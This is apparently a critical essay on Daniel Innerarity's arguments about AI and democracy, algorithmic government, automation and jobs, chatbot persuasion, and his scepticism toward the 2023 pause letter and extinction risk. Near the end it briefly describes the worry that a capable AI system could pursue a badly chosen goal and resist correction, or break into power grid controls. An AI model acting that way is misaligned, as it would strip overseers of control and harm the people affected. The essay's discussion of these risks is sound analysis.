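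He conceded more openly on deliberation. Asked whether it too was a necessary fiction, he told UOC "Yes, it's a fiction", though one that helps to limit the mere adding up of interests. He also said he doesn't really know how deliberative democracy is achieved. This weakens his argument, because if real elections and parliaments also mostly add up interests, he has been comparing an ideal with a machine. He can still say that a parliament has an opposition and a public record, so people can watch the bargaining and object to it. A system that turns people's data traces into policy has nothing similar unless someone builds it.

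He also has a more practical defence of democracy, which he traces to Spinoza. He argues that people are unlikely to keep making the same mistake unanimously, and that democracy makes this even less likely because it has an opposition and free criticism. In the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Spinoza argued that the majority of a large assembly will hardly ever agree on the same absurdity. Innerarity extends this to whether a mistake lasts over time. A country may vote for something foolish, but somebody will keep complaining and may win the next election.

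The argument assumes that people make different mistakes. If everyone takes advice from the same few AI systems, they may all make the same mistakes, which is a good reason not to let one model set policy from everybody's data traces. This may also be a problem for Hidalgo's market, if most of the algorithms on sale run on the same underlying models. Cardenal asked whether much of the public shares this view of democracy, and Innerarity did not say.

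Defending democracy because it makes fewer mistakes means defending it by its results. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has studied everything in digital form and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He argues that someone who values democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand over power once such a system did better. Innerarity can reject that conclusion because he ultimately bases legitimacy on the citizens' power to decide, whether they use it well or badly. Lechterman considers a related defence, that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making. He is unsure how strong it is, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice.

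Cardenal's last challenge was that many people already care only about results. Innerarity agreed that the pressure is tremendous, and said he had been surprised to meet educated democrats who think the Chinese model is "not so bad after all". A 2021 survey by IE University, which Lechterman cites, found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. Innerarity wants scholars to produce a more attractive theory of procedures, but he says politicians also have to deliver better results, or they will be powerless against people who would give up everything else to get them. He thus concedes that a fair procedure may need good results to survive, even if it can be legitimate without them.

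### Haste and deliberation

Innerarity told Silverio that Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel promote the idea that the world's great problems can't be solved within democratic values and procedures. He granted that democracies struggle with climate change and inequality, but said that doing away with time, people and debate is not a solution.

This description of a conflict between haste and deliberation fits Musk better than Thiel. When the interview appeared in April 2025, Musk was the public face of a White House cost-cutting drive that had begun to dismantle agencies with little debate in Congress. Thiel wrote in a 2009 essay that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He objected there to what voters choose, so a faster parliament would not satisfy him.

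Innerarity also agrees with much of the case for moving quickly. In the Brazilian interview, he said that states are too slow. He said the state once drove modern societies forward but now seems to hold them back, and that at best its institutions repair the damage done by the economy and technology. He gives another reason to hurry in the UNESCO report, where he argues that oversight of AI has to come before the harm because large companies can easily pay a fine and the damage often cannot be undone.

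The best case for faster, AI-assisted government starts from these admissions. Delay harms people too, including the Dutch parents who waited years for compensation. Much of the delay in government comes from work other than deliberation, such as reading thousands of consultation responses, checking a draft against existing law, working out what each option would cost and clearing a backlog of claims. AI could do a lot of this in hours and leave elected politicians more time to argue. Innerarity has little reason to object, since he accepts that algorithms help with this kind of work.

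Some of this work requires more judgment than it appears to. Whoever summarises ten thousand responses decides which complaints count as the same, and whoever estimates the cost of three options has left out others. Innerarity insists that citizens must be able to reopen goals, priorities and methods at any time, which they can't do if they never learn about the omitted options. The extra speed may also benefit the wrong people. He told the Brazilian journal that legislatures already struggle to control governments that move faster than they do, and the gap will widen if ministries get the software and parliaments don't. By his own premises, he could accept a faster government if the opposition, the courts and the citizens affected got the same help.

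In September 2026 the journal Recerca published *Democracia algorítmica*, an issue co-edited by Innerarity that gives some idea of what interests scholars in his field now. It includes articles on participatory democracy through technology, the way from the black box to "democratic intelligibility", political participation on TikTok and citizens' responses to the "algorithmic turn" in politics. Judging by the titles, the contributors care less about whether a machine could govern than about what citizens can still do when so much of politics runs through algorithms. The slowness of the state, which Innerarity considers a grave problem, does not appear in any of the titles.

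## What he answers when asked about AI risk and jobs

Innerarity says he wants to calm people down. He told UOC that the public suffers from "digital hysteria", a mix of wildly inflated hopes and disproportionate panic, and he called his book an anti-anxiety drug. He had described the same mood soon after ChatGPT appeared, when he wrote in *Moratoire artificiel* (Innerarity, 2023), an article for the French magazine Esprit, that AI has set off recurring waves of great hopes and apocalyptic fears since the 1970s.

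Calling a panic disproportionate requires knowing roughly how big the danger is, and Innerarity thinks it is too early to know. In the book's conclusion, which Urteaga quotes, he writes that AI has reached a stage of expectations and fears, and that nobody can take stock of it yet. His reassurance may be right, but by his own account the evidence to support it does not exist yet. He also told UOC that careful thought about intelligence, control and democracy would let people calibrate their hopes and fears. That is a better aim than calming people, since someone who calibrates a fear may find that it was too small.

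His best-known reassurance, "This is going to end well", comes from his lecture in Santiago. According to ECLAC, he was answering his own question about whether new technologies would ruin democracy, so he was not making a forecast about jobs or human survival. Eight days later, at CaixaForum Macaya, he based the same forecast on the difference between human and machine intelligence. If that argument works, software won't replace politicians, but democracy could still decay under human politicians. In the Santiago lecture, he said that the "transmission belt" between citizens, their representatives and institutions was working badly.

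Innerarity is more guarded in print. In the introduction to his book, he writes that the way people govern these technologies could destroy democracy or strengthen it. He also calls it unscientific to present one particular future as inevitable. He was criticizing people who predict disaster, but the criticism applies equally to a speaker who tells an audience that all will be well. One optimistic sentence in a keynote is reasonable encouragement, but he hasn't argued for that conclusion.

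### Tasks, jobs and spare hours

In the Ethic interview, Silverio said that robots would probably eliminate many jobs, and asked what new social contract could keep societies democratic and prevent "technofeudalism", in which the owners of technology rule much as feudal lords did. Innerarity replied that people should talk about tasks rather than jobs. Every job contains several tasks, he said, and machines will take over some of them, which is often good because much of that work is hard and repetitive. He pointed out that people work less than they did in the exhausting days of the Industrial Revolution. If they act well, he said, they could enter an era with less work, which would also be lighter and better shared. He warned that this would not be easy and that managing the conflicts would take democratic debate.

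Much of this is sensible. An accountant whose software fills in the forms still has clients to advise. But the distinction between tasks and jobs doesn't determine how many accountants a firm will keep. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week and software takes over two-fifths of their work, which leaves 240 hours. The firm could put all ten on a 24-hour week. It could also keep six on 40 hours and dismiss the other four, or find more clients and keep everybody busy. The software replaces the same tasks in each case. Innerarity hopes for something like the 24-hour week, presumably without a matching cut in pay, but the technology doesn't make employers choose it.

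The extra clients are the best reason for optimism. When American banks installed cash machines, each branch needed fewer tellers. But this also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers did not fall for decades. Then online banking gave customers much less reason to visit a branch. AI may resemble the cash machine in some trades and online banking in others, and Innerarity's answer gives no way to tell which.

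The history he appeals to is less comforting than he suggests. In Britain, output per worker grew during the first decades of the nineteenth century while real wages barely rose, a lag that the economic historian Robert Allen calls Engels' pause. Spain got its general eight-hour day in 1919, after a 44-day strike that began at an electricity company in Barcelona. Machines made shorter hours affordable, but workers had to fight for them and governments had to write them into law.

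Innerarity names no policy that might do the same today, such as a shorter legal working week, a tax on the gains or a guaranteed income. He leaves the matter to democratic debate. Spain debated one such policy soon afterwards, when the government proposed cutting the legal working week from 40 hours to 37.5 with no loss of pay. Congress voted the bill down in September 2025, five months after the interview. Opponents talked mostly about the cost to small businesses, not about AI. Still, the difficulty of agreeing on a cut of two and a half hours suggests that debate alone may not achieve a "better shared" result.

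Silverio may have taken the phrase "social contract" from the book, whose seventh chapter is about a new technological one. In Urteaga's summary, the chapter concerns the relationship between humans and machines, including their similarities and differences. The contract has little to do with wages, and the chapter's headings do not mention employers or employees.

Ten months before the Ethic interview, interviewers from the Brazilian journal asked Innerarity a similar question: why has technology that saves so much time not given people more leisure for art and philosophy? His answer was gloomier. He agreed that this was a paradox, since technology frees people from tasks and then subjects them to new constraints. He attributed it to permanent connection, which creates opportunities but also has its losers. The internet was supposed to spread power, he said, but it filled up with new intermediaries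 and new concentrations of power. That account raises the question of why the gains from AI would be distributed any better. This is probably the best objection to what he told Silverio, though he did not raise it then.

A benchmark published six months after the interview is relevant to Innerarity's claim that machines take over tasks and not whole jobs. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. Evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 per cent of the projects. This result is consistent with Innerarity's claim, but later agents may do better.

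A freelance animator's client pays for a whole project, so a client who gets a good film from a model has no tasks left to offer the animator. The index measures complete pieces of paid work, so a high score would fit poorly with the idea that machines only relieve people of the dull parts of their jobs.

Innerarity told his Santiago audience that robots doing certain tasks does not mean "we are going to end up without work". He may be right about total employment, but a firm can shed jobs without dismissing anybody, and Spanish employers who find it expensive to dismiss permanent staff have a particular reason to do so. An employer of accountants could let four retire and replace none of them. Nobody would have a dismissal to contest, and a graduate who never got an interview might not suspect that software was involved. Innerarity counts on democratic debate to manage the conflicts, but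 these losses may not cause a conflict that anyone notices.

### Persuasion

When Cardenal asked him at UOC about the erosion of personal autonomy, Innerarity's whole reply was again the diagnosis of hysteria. He had warned of that erosion himself, but he neither defended the warning nor withdrew it. When asked which principle should guide the use of AI in education so that it strengthens students' autonomy, he named none and said that digital and face-to-face teaching can both develop good habits of thought.

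He came closer to an answer in *Esprit*, where he mentioned a young man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot. He remarked that people treat this as new, as if they had forgotten the suicides that followed Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in the eighteenth century. The comparison is a useful reminder that harmful influence is older than computers, but a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to what the person has just typed.

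Even so, a chatbot that argues openly need not threaten anyone's autonomy. Innerarity hopes citizens will change their minds when they hear a good argument. Much depends on whether the claims are true and whether the other side can afford an equally good advocate. A party that relies on human canvassers has to find thousands of people willing to knock on doors, and a company with a persuasive model doesn't. Innerarity's own search engine example applies here. A chatbot could argue openly and honestly, and satisfy every ethics code, while one private firm decided which causes it argued for. He could have given Cardenal that answer without causing undue alarm.

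### The pause letter, superintelligence and extinction

His fullest statement on catastrophe is still his response in Esprit to the open letter of 2023. He called the letter alarmist about hypothetical risks and said human intelligence was less threatened than people who fear "digital supremacism" suppose. He wrote that ChatGPT was less extraordinary than it seemed, that human defeats at chess and Go had not been catastrophes, and that the uncertainty new technologies bring had always been temporary.

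Some of his objections don't fit the letter. He found it unclear what should stop, but the signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and said that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. They also asked for "at least" six months, so they had not promised that six would be enough. Innerarity suspected an alliance of companies that were losing the race, and noted that Elon Musk had signed after dismantling the ethics committees in his own firms. That is a fair reason to distrust Musk, but it doesn't affect how large the danger is.

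He is more persuasive when he argues that delay carries risks too, because more intelligent systems might save lives. Anyone who proposes a pause has to count those risks. He compares regulating AI to the philosopher Otto Neurath's ship, which its sailors must repair on the open sea because they can't take it into port. The comparison works well against people who want to start again from nothing, but less well against people who want to slow down, since sailors usually slow down when their hull is damaged.

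The version in the 2025 book is a little more careful. Innerarity drops the remarks about chess and Go from this passage and writes that apocalyptic scenarios distract people from the problems of an AI that is not yet general. By writing "yet", he concedes that AI could become general, and he describes general AI as a future that could arrive suddenly. He adds that AI doesn't have to surpass people to cause trouble, which is true, but few people who fear superintelligence would deny it. He also credits the letter with alerting the public, so it is unclear how much it distracted anyone.

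In October 2025 he spoke at the Basque Country's technology park. *Euskadi ante la responsabilidad de crear tecnología confiable* (Astobiza and Ausín, 2026) reports that he invited the audience to move past two metaphors, the "rebellion of the machines" and the human recovery of control, and to think instead of humans and machines as evolving together. He had told Silverio something similar, and blamed science fiction for the idea of a gigantic battle between humans and machines.

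Many safety researchers fear that a capable system will pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction because correction would get in the way. Rebellion is indeed a poor description of this, since such a system needs no grievance against anybody, but giving up the metaphor doesn't address the worry. Control is harder to give up, because somebody has to be able to stop a system that goes wrong. Innerarity presumably agrees, since his book sets out to find a workable idea of control.

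Innerarity gives no direct answer on extinction to UOC, Ethic or the Brazilian journal, and he attaches no probability to it when he discusses the letter. Silverio came nearest to the subject when he asked what risks people would run if they abandoned their capacity for reflection as a species. Innerarity said they would lose their ability to innovate and transform themselves, so the risk he described was stagnation. A month after the Basque talk, he joined Albert Sabater, Oriol Pujol and Cecilia Rikap for the Barcelona debate on accelerating, slowing or not deploying AI. The University of Barcelona listed existential risk among the themes, but it published the debate as a recording, without a summary of each speaker's arguments.

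Some of the people who build AI do estimate the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Innerarity could reasonably reply, as he writes in the book, that success in building a technology does not make someone an authority on its future. Hubinger's figure is also a judgement that nobody can check against past cases, though the same uncertainty should make people wary of confident claims that there is no risk.

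Innerarity's other replies are weaker. His complaint about unscientific prophecy doesn't apply to Hubinger's estimate, because a one-in-ten chance is not an inevitable future. Things may well turn out fine at those odds, but governments would still have reason to do a great deal about the risk. Pointing out what today's AI can't do doesn't answer Hubinger either, because he is worried about later systems. Innerarity cites the EU's AI Act as the realistic alternative to a pause, and says it took four years to pass, with two more for member states to implement it. Its passage took closer to three years, but a second law on that timetable would still take about five years in total, half of Hubinger's decade.

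Innerarity's main argument, that machines lack the judgement and the popular authorisation to govern, can't fill this gap, because an AI system could do enormous harm without governing anything. Breaking into the controls of a power grid is much closer to his well-structured problems, at which he says machines excel, than to his political ones, because the goal is clear and success is easy to recognise. If machines also lack common sense, as he believes, the danger grows, since a person with common sense might stop to ask whether anybody could want the result. A lack of legitimacy offers no protection either. Generals who stage a coup have no popular authorisation and may govern badly, but they still take power. Innerarity could therefore accept Hubinger's estimate without changing his position on who has the right to rule.
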